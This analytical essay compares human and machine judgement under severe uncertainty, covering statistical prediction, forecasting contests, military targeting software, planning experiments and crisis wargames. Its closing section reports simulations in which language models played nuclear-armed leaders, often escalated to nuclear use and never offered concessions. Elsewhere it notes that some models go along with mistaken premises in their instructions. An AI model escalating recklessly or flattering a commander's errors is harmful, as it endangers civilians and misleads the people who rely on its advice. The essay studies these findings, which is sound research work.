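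The broken-leg argument works only if the person knows a decisive fact that the machine lacks. The person must also recognise such facts reliably, because people can think a fact is decisive when it is not. Suppose a formula gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, and ten of its 100 errors happen because it lacks such a fact. A supervisor corrects all ten, but also overrules the formula in 30 other cases that merely look special, and the formula had 27 of those right. The supervisor gains 13 correct answers and loses 27, so the total falls from 900 to 886. Meehl thought people should very seldom overrule a formula. Experiments have since measured how often overrides help.

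### Formulas against experts

Meehl's warning came from his own research. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) he reviewed about twenty studies that compared simple statistical formulas with experts such as psychologists and counsellors. The outcomes they predicted included success in training, breaches of parole and recovery from mental illness. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of the studies. They only combined a few recorded facts. An expert could also interview the person and consider anything they noticed, but the interview rarely helped.

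Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a crude formula often predicts better than experts do. The usual method is to work out from past outcomes how much weight each fact deserves. Dawes instead put every fact on a common scale, gave it a plus or minus sign according to whether it suggested a higher or lower outcome, and added them up. He concluded that people are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them.

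Equal weights are also useful when conditions change, because they are not fitted to the accidents of one set of data. Gigerenzer reports that their advantage over fitted weights appears to be greatest when researchers develop a formula in one population and apply it in another, such as at a different hospital. So even where complex programs struggle, an expert's unaided judgement is not automatically the better choice, since a simple sum is also available. Somebody still has to choose the facts and decide whether each one raises or lowers the total, which is hard in a war where nobody knows whether having two phones makes a man more or less likely to be a fighter.

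Experts lose partly because they are inconsistent. Dawes described studies in which researchers fitted a formula to an expert's past judgements. The formula often predicted better than the expert because it applied the expert's policy consistently. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such inconsistency "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. They asked executives at an insurance company how much two of its underwriters would differ when pricing the same risk. The executives guessed 10 or 15%, but the typical difference was 55%.

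Noise adds to error in the same way as bias does:

average squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose ten civilians are in a building, and five analysts estimate 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16. Their estimates average 10, so they have no bias, but their average squared error is 18. A program that always answers 12 is biased, but its squared error is only 4. An army can also measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving the same file to several officers and comparing their answers. Measuring noise is therefore especially useful under severe uncertainty, when it may be impossible to score anyone's accuracy.

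The same example shows the danger of relying on one program. If the five analysts pool their estimates, they get 10, which is more accurate than the program's estimate because their independent errors cancel. Having more units use the same program would not reduce its error. In the Kickstarter test, the rankings from most versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 were very similar, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97, while the human investors agreed with one another much less. A mistake in one of those models would probably appear in the others too. However, pooling did little for the managers in that test, as their combined ranking barely beat guessing.

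Some expert intuition is reliable. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and experienced nurses often meet both conditions. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, although they may feel just as confident, and Kahneman and Klein warned against treating confidence as a sign of accuracy.

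Some military skills pass this test. A gunner on a range sees where each round lands. But an analyst who decides from a video that a house holds fighters may never learn who was inside. If nobody investigates, a wrong guess can be recorded as a success. Enemies also change their habits, so cues that worked last year may mislead this year.

These conditions weaken the claim that people generally judge better than machines under uncertainty. When a situation is regular and feedback is prompt, engineers can usually collect the data to train a machine. Without these conditions, experts have had no chance to learn, and Kahneman and Klein thought that simple formulas would often outperform them. An experienced soldier may still judge better than a machine when the cues are regular but no sensor records them, as when a market is unusually quiet.

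### Language models and unfamiliar problems

Most of these arguments concern programs that engineers trained for one task on one kind of data. Language models are different because their training text covers crocodiles, broken legs and farm tools, whether or not anybody expected those to matter. This somewhat weakens the broken-leg argument, since a model given news of the professor's accident can infer that he will stay at home. People keep their advantage when nobody has recorded the decisive fact, such as the patrol leader's arrangement with the watchman.

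Felin and Holweg claimed that a language model cannot reason, generate new knowledge or solve new problems. That claim is now out of date. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

The benchmark in that title, ARC-AGI-3, tests theory-building more directly. It consists of small video games that come without rules, instructions or a stated goal. A player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out by experiment what the squares are and what counts as winning. Its makers had promised in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that the test would be "easy for humans, hard for AI". *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring, which divides a human baseline number of actions by the number a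 model takes and squares the result. If the baseline for a level is 10 actions and a model needs 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51%, and by July the best verified score was 7.78%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), who report these figures in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, thought the models could do much better with a different harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. Their harness has the model write its theory of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan the next moves. With two of Anthropic's Claude models, it scored 99% on the public games. This method is close to what Felin and Holweg described as distinctively human: forming a hypothesis, testing it by acting, and revising it.

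By September a new model could do much of this in the test's standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score as 62.7%, the score a player would get by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model reached 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's successor scored 100% in December with a special set-up, and that the winner of the year's open competition scored 72.56% with a program that runs offline. Running offline matters for weapons that may lose their connection.

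This rapid progress has made some recent lists of human strengths out of date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) says people keep a decisive advantage on truly novel problems, citing ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles on which the leading models scored under 5% in 2025. The winning program of 2026 scored 91.25%. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), individual people average 60% on those puzzles and panels of experts solve them all.

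Doing well at unfamiliar games does not show that a model would do well in an unfamiliar town. A wrong move in a game only uses up a move, so the player can learn by trial and error, and nobody is trying to deceive the player by disguising the coloured squares. Performance also depends on the harness. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings, one of which let the model keep its earlier reasoning. An army that tests a model in one set-up and fields it in another may therefore get very different performance.

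Margondai and colleagues also credit people with recognizing when they do not know something. They cite research in which language models stated 80 to 100% confidence whether they were right or wrong. However, that research dates from 2024, and they cite no study for their claim that human experts usually know the limits of their competence. That claim is also hard to reconcile with Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence.

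*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) provides limited evidence of how models respond when no objective probability exists. The researchers put 36 such questions to four models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. On six questions, all four replied that the answer could not be determined. On five, they all gave the same definite answer, which the researchers took as a sign of a shared assumption. The researchers were screening questions for a later study, not testing whether people or machines judge better. But an army that consulted several models as a safeguard could mistake such agreement for confirmation.

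Orders, like facts, can be ambiguous. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models 30 management problems with vague aims, missing information or conflicting requirements. The models gave better advice after people had cleared up the ambiguities, and they improved most at keeping to the stated constraints. For a strike, those constraints would include the rules on whom the force may attack. When instructions rested on a mistaken premise, some models challenged it and others went along with it, so a commander who was wrong about a village might get a warning from one model and encouragement from another.

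## Do people still forecast new events better than machines?

Forecasting contests are the largest direct comparison of human and machine judgement about the future. The Kickstarter test used 30 projects, while the biggest contests use hundreds or thousands of questions on subjects such as elections, wars and prices. Most of the questions are about future events, so a language model cannot have memorised the answers.

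The strongest human competitors are superforecasters, people who have been among the most accurate in tournament after tournament, mainly on geopolitical questions. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire an 80% chance of lasting the month:

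- If it lasts, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it collapses, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks the chance is 80%, answering 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while answering 100% gives 0.20.

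### From a clear human lead to likely parity

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that releases new questions every two weeks. Its "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A program generates its "dataset questions", such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, by filling in templates from public statistics. To compare machines with people, the researchers recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters to answer samples from a set of 200 questions, and scored each group's median forecast.

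The superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122 (lower scores are better). The superforecasters' lead over both was far too large to be due to chance. The model's instructions included the current crowd forecast for each market question. Without those forecasts, the best model score was 0.136.

Superforecasters' lead over AI systems then narrowed. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, called the remaining lead modest, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presented an AI system whose performance on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which identified several systems at that level.

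The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another analyses their reasoning to produce a final probability. The institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters differed in accuracy and got a p-value of 0.41. If they were equally accurate, a gap at least as large would appear by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16. A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference between two competitors, and the institute said its results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

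Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for a named AI system. The institute gave this result more weight than the AI systems' success on dataset questions, where machines benefit from looking up numbers and computing base rates. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the finding within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and have answered different questions. The institute compares the two groups by adjusting scores for the difficulty of the questions, and it acknowledges that this comparison gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

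Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and had barely updated their forecasts, although randomised trials show that teams beat individuals. The objection is partly wrong, because Karger and colleagues describe a group stage, starting about halfway through the nine-day experiment, in which the superforecasters could read one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. They still had less time than they might have for a client's question, which they might discuss and revise for weeks.

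The complaint about data-heavy questions is harder to answer. Even the market questions include one on whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely work out from climate data. Good Judgment's clients tend to ask about new geopolitical situations, where there is little data.

Its last objection was that AI systems might be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, tested this on more than 400,000 forecasts in *The Copier Line*. The test used an index on which higher scores are better and always answering 50% gives a score of 50.

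| Forecaster on market questions | Index score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Copying the price therefore cannot alone explain the score of Cassi's system. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and some wrote that they used it. But the objection is sound for most AI entries. Dominus tested 527 forecasters, and 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for running so many tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

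A market price summarises what many other forecasters think, most of them probably human. Parity on market questions means that the best AI system improves on that price about as much as superforecasters do. These results matter for war because a crew watching a house has no such price to start from, and without one the baseline models did little better than always answering 50%.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market data. Before a rate cut in September 2025, the superforecasters gave the cut a probability of 100%, the market gave it one in the low 90s, and the AI system was at times below 90%. This is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement, because answering 100% instead of 90% improves a Brier score by only 0.01 if the event happens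 and worsens it by 0.19 if it does not.

### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of an old human baseline by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 comparison. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their track records and gave them three days for each question. The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which were hidden from the bots. Metaculus picked the ten bots with the best results on other questions, then compared the two teams' combined forecasts on 99 shared questions.

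For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(*b*/*h*),

where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability that the humans gave. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better. The table gives the averages from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Its third column converts each average into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals put at 50%.

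| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability when professionals gave 50% | Significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% | No |

The summer report, dated 1 December 2026, puts the professionals ahead by 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Either side could still have a modest advantage. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37.

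Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer season, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. The bots nearly tied with the professionals only when their team was limited to good bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In July 2026 Good Judgment still cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", but the spring and summer results show that claim is now out of date.

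Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup in which people and bots compete individually. Each season has about fifty questions, such as whether the United States will attack Iran, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander. People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and an AI system came third. The summer Cup was the first won by an AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

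With only fifty questions, luck strongly affects who comes first. The forecaster Robert de Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) nevertheless withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He works with Preseen, the company whose system came third in spring, so he has an interest in the matter.

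He still thinks people have better judgement than language models, because they have learned from living how things tend to go. But he now believes that forecasters often use judgement as a shortcut when a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do the full analysis. Preseen's system, for example, read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia. De Neufville adds that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so AI may have raised even the human scores in recent contests.

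In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, and that good forecasters were already close to the limit of accuracy. Their prediction has held so far, since the best AI systems match trained teams but do not beat them. If both are now near the limit, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the tie to last. But a tie does not support the argument that humans should keep control because they are more competent.

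### Questions that contests leave out

A contest question must have precise wording and an answer that everyone will eventually accept. Most also resolve soon. The first ForecastBench results, for example, covered forecasts for 7 to 180 days ahead. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Many contest questions are fairly easy. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the crowd considered them almost settled.

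Decisions to strike can lack all of these features. If nobody ever learns who was in a house, there is no outcome to use in computing a Brier score.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many participants in a survey by the institute thought AI did well where data were plentiful but struggled with geopolitical judgement where data were sparse. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) provides some evidence for the second point. It tested whether language models could predict the escalation of conflicts, including 210 cases from seven countries with little coverage, such as Burkina Faso, Myanmar and Yemen. One model, Llama, predicted escalation in every case and was right in about a quarter of them.

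An army that acted on those warnings would have responded to about three false alarms for every real escalation. However, the researchers asked the model directly, without the news searches and multiple models that the best contest systems use. They also compared it with statistical baselines rather than with people, who may know no more than the model about a thinly reported war.

### What happens if we strike?

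A commander needs to know how the chance of further attacks will differ depending on whether the force strikes. This calls for conditional forecasts, which estimate the chance of one event if another happens. The probability of *B* given *A* is

P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*A*),

so a forecaster has to understand how the two events are connected. Early language models were poor at this. When Karger and colleagues asked about pairs of events, the best model scored 0.130 and the superforecasters 0.076, about twice the gap on single questions. The superforecasters had not actually forecast the pairs. The researchers derived their scores by treating the events in each pair as independent, which probably made the superforecasters look less accurate than they would have been.

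More recently, Alexander (2026) interviewed people at the Forecasting Research Institute for *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test, so for now the evidence that humans lead on these questions consists of expert opinion and results for older systems.

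Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a commander. Suppose an army mostly strikes militia leaders when their groups are strong, and an analyst compares 50 months that had a strike with 50 that did not.

| Militia | Months with a strike | Attacks then rose | Months without a strike | Attacks then rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 28 (70%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Weak | 10 | 1 (10%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
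| All | 50 | 29 (58%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

Attacks rose after 58% of the months with strikes and 32% of those without, so a forecaster who gave these figures as probabilities would score well. But if strength is the only other factor, each strike lowered the chance of a rise by ten percentage points. Strikes look harmful in the totals because the army chose to strike in the worst months.

The commander needs a causal forecast, which estimates the difference the strike makes. Alexander describes a method that, like the table's upper rows, divides the future into branches according to whatever else might affect the outcome. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 branches, which are far too many for a human team, but a machine can handle them easily. At least one company does something similar, though no study has tested how well it works. The method also depends on somebody including the right factors,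 and an army may not know how strong a militia is, or that its strength matters.

Causal forecasts are hard to score because we see only what follows from the decision that was actually made. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what difference the decision makes. Alexander argues that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions may be similar in the game and in the world. This assumption may fail in war, where an enemy can respond in ways that no game's rules allow.

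### Failing to foresee AI progress

Forecasters have also done badly on AI progress, where past trends were a poor guide. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. The Brier score for that forecast is 0.90, worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a systematic fault. Some experts Alexander consulted deny that AI is a special case.

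The forecasting contests may be another example. According to Good Judgment, in a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Five months later, several systems had matched the baseline. The dates could still prove right for when AI clearly beats it. But human and AI forecasters have tended to make the same mistake about overall AI progress, so using one to check the other would have done little to correct it.

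## How do people and machines compare on military tasks?

Besides estimating probabilities, soldiers and officers have to recognise a tank in a poor image, decide how many civilian deaths an attack can justify, draw up plans at short notice and respond when a rival state moves its warships. Some of these tasks have right answers. An object either is a tank or is not, and a plan fails if its aircraft run out of fuel. The others have no known right answer, so a test can show that people and machines decide differently but not which decides better.

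### Recognising targets

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for finding people and vehicles in drone video. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported a 2024 comparison in which soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Maven's figure fell to 30% in snow.

Snow is an example of distribution shift. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's software was not adapted to the country, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. The software then began to find targets. But if the 2024 figures describe that year's software, two years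 of retraining had not solved the problem of snow.

Snow can hide a tank from the software by chance, but an enemy who learns what the software misses can create such conditions on purpose. A score from ordinary images therefore probably overstates how well the software would do against deliberate deception. The soldiers' 84% would presumably fall too, since armies invented camouflage to fool people. A fair test would show the soldiers and the software the same disguised vehicles and decoys, and would also report the soldiers' score in snow.

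The percentages above count only the tanks that each side found, not the false alarms. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book about Maven, reports that more than half of the software's early detections were wrong. During a live raid in the same period, however, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Software that flags anything remotely suspicious will find more hidden people but also raise more false alarms. How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. An analyst with time to look again loses a few seconds on each one, but a weapon that attacked everything the early software flagged would have hit the wrong thing more often than the right one.

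The machine did worse than humans on tanks, according to the 2024 figures. This contradicts a Maven team member who told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human." He had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 and said an algorithm would never have taken the shot.

More recent accounts cover speed more than accuracy. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from a Washington think tank, explains the platform that now displays Maven's detections on a map alongside other intelligence. It cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS adds that the platform has improved dramatically since then and can speed up decisions without losing rigour. But its evidence concerns the number of targets and the time taken, and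 a cell can process more targets without judging more of them correctly. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate.

Results are weaker still for autonomous drones, which must recognise a target with no analyst to confirm it. Manson says in the interview that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the drones the Pentagon is developing. Engineers trained a version of Maven's software on images from the Pacific, and it could sometimes recognise Chinese destroyers. Fitting the software to many kinds of drone was difficult, and some manufacturers preferred their own algorithms. Planners told her they would accept more mistakes at sea than on land, at least in an area that civilian ships had been given time to leave.

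Software should be judged against different baselines when it searches for targets and when it confirms them. CSIS repeats an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images that a single company's satellites collected in a day in 2022. Without software, nobody would look at most of those images, so a detector that finds 60% of the tanks is a large improvement. For the decision to attack a particular vehicle, software should be compared with a trained analyst who has the same images and the same amount of time. Judging by the 2024 figures, Maven is useful for search but a poor substitute for that analyst.

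These results are weaker evidence that people do better under severe uncertainty. Once a test has measured how often software mistakes a truck for a tank, the chance of error is an ordinary risk, as long as conditions stay the same. The first winter in Ukraine is closer to severe uncertainty, because the Americans were using the software in conditions nobody had prepared it for. The software did badly, which supports the view that people do better in such conditions, but measuring their advantage would require a score for people in the same conditions.

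### Weighing civilian deaths

Even if the tank is recognised, it may be wrong to attack it when a family lives next door. In *Unreliable Protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule to such cases. They questioned laypeople, academic specialists in the law and ethics of war, and military officers from two countries. The Israel Democracy Institute, where Sulitzeanu-Kenan is a researcher, puts the numbers at 289 specialists, from 11 countries, and 234 officers.

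The researchers judged reliability by whether members of a group gave similar answers, whether the answers changed with facts that ought to matter, and whether they stayed the same despite irrelevant influences. Officers and academics adjusted their answers well to relevant facts, but laypeople did not. Neither group of experts came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves.

People can respond to the right facts and still disagree on the answer. Suppose one officer would accept two civilian deaths to kill a junior commander and five to kill a senior one, while another would accept 20 and 50. Both give the target's importance the same weight, raising their limit by the same proportion. But if an attack on the senior commander would kill ten civilians, the first officer would consider it a serious violation and the second would consider it lawful, so the civilians' protection would depend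 on which officer was on duty.

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* reports a separate experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings. They too responded to relevant facts. Dawes's clinical experts also knew which facts mattered, but he could check their judgements against what happened to their patients.

Nothing comparable exists for proportionality. The death toll cannot serve as the right answer, because the rule concerns the harm that a commander expected. Knowing the toll may also distort later judgements of the decision. *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019) tested this possibility on laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience.

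Without a right answer to compare against, no experiment can show whether officers or machines judge proportionality more accurately. A machine would almost automatically be more consistent, because engineers can set a program to give the same answer to the same case every time, and an army can install it everywhere. This would remove the noise between officers but leave an unknown bias. Whoever set the program's limit would also be deciding for every officer in the army. If the program allowed 50 deaths in a strike on a senior commander, an officer who would have stopped at five could no longer protect anyone by applying that lower limit.

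Language models could take the same test as the officers. A useful version would vary the value of the target and the number of civilians to see whether the answers changed in the right direction, then vary only the wording to see whether they stayed the same. A fair human baseline would be an officer with a legal adviser, because armies are supposed to make such decisions that way.

The uncertainty in this task is severe, but it concerns values more than facts, so people should do well here if the argument for human decision is right. The experiment found that trained people disagree widely. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up by three of the researchers, argues that this disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer practical guidance at all. It proposes approaching the rule through virtue ethics, the tradition that asks what a person of good character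 would do. This would give a reason to want a person in charge, but only because the decision expresses someone's character, since nobody has shown that the person gets the number right.

### Planning an attack

The best software has beaten people at planning by a wide margin. The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which people and software work on the same kinds of battle-management problem.

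The second experiment, in 2025, used about 20 problems. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people without it. After two weeks of development, it was about as accurate as those teams. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software was about 400 times faster than human staff but that some of its plans would not have worked. Both accounts can be true, because people also make plans that would not work.

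The third experiment measured how often people and software produced workable courses of action, which are outline plans for using the available forces. The US Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's options met the same standard. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January that at least one of the algorithms made fewer errors than the people did.

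The 97% is the best system's result, while the 48% describes human performance in general. It would be fairer to compare the best system with the best planners, or the average system with the average planner. The choice of which humans and systems to compare made a large difference in Metaculus's forecasting contests. The human planners also used traditional methods. Planners with software that automatically checked fuel and distances might well do better than 48%, and most armies could provide such software while leaving the planning to people.

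These problems also involved little severe uncertainty. The software accounted for fuel, time limits, routes, risk and which aircraft should fly together. Most of these can be calculated, and evaluators can check a plan against them. No enemy was trying to disrupt the plan once it was made. The result fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that machines do well where data are plentiful and the goal is clear. It counts against the broad claim that people plan better than machines, but it does not show whether people or machines would plan better against an opponent whose intentions were unknown.

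Machines can produce plans faster than people can check them. In the second experiment, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 plans in an hour. If 70% were valid, the rate the Air Force gives for one algorithm before a proposed correction, more than 1,800 of each system's plans would be faulty. The general who described the experiment to reporters said that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans. At 30 seconds each, checking 6,000 plans would take 50 hours. In practice, an officer would look only at the few plans the software ranked highest, and so would depend on its ranking.

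### Deciding in a crisis

Wargames come closer to severe uncertainty because players must guess an opponent's intentions. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran the same game with people and with language models. The people were 214 national security experts in 48 teams, with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government and universities. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in versions OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024.

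In the scenario, an American aircraft carrier and its escorts face a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. Each team advises the President, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. The team first recommends rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever the team advises, the President then uses the weapon, which misfires and kills members of the Chinese militia. The team must then plan a response to China's reaction. Each language model played a whole team by writing out a discussion among six imaginary advisers and then choosing from the same 21 actions as the human teams.

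GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, with no statistically significant difference. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the oldest model looked the most human on this count. Yet when the researchers added the President's priorities to its briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to recommend firing on the Chinese vessels, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. Because the count treats every action as equally important, it can hide a difference in how often a model chooses an action that could start a war.

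The results of this experiment were mixed, although *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises them as showing that language models were significantly more aggressive than experts. All three models had a stronger preference than the experts for holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they answered straight away, and moved closer to the human level when they first wrote out a discussion. GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts as its discussions got longer.

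The imaginary advisers also made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that they must disagree. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist, or every one as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the actions chosen. A real team is valuable under uncertainty partly because its members disagree. An officer who read one of these transcripts might mistakenly think that six advisers with different points of view had debated the decision.

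Lamparth and colleagues designed the game so that no action, including doing nothing, was best. Their experiment can therefore show how much the models' choices differed from the experts', but not whether the experts were right. The human baseline is good because the experts and the models played the same game, though the models tested are now out of date.

Payne's own simulations used newer models and had no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only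 the side that had made the move was told it was an accident. The simulation was designed to create severe uncertainty about the opponent's honesty and the meaning of its last move.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation. Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two, so 7% is a single case.

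| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the simulation's accidents escalated a lesser strike or threat. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 moves.

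The models were often good at predicting each other until the pattern changed. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On the last turn before the deadline, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing its opponent's record of threats without action, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. In another game, Gemini noted that the repeated empty threats might conceal a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. This shows that a model can mention the decisive possibility in its reasoning and then give it too little weight in its forecast. Human intelligence services have made the same mistake, so these games don't prove that people would have done better.

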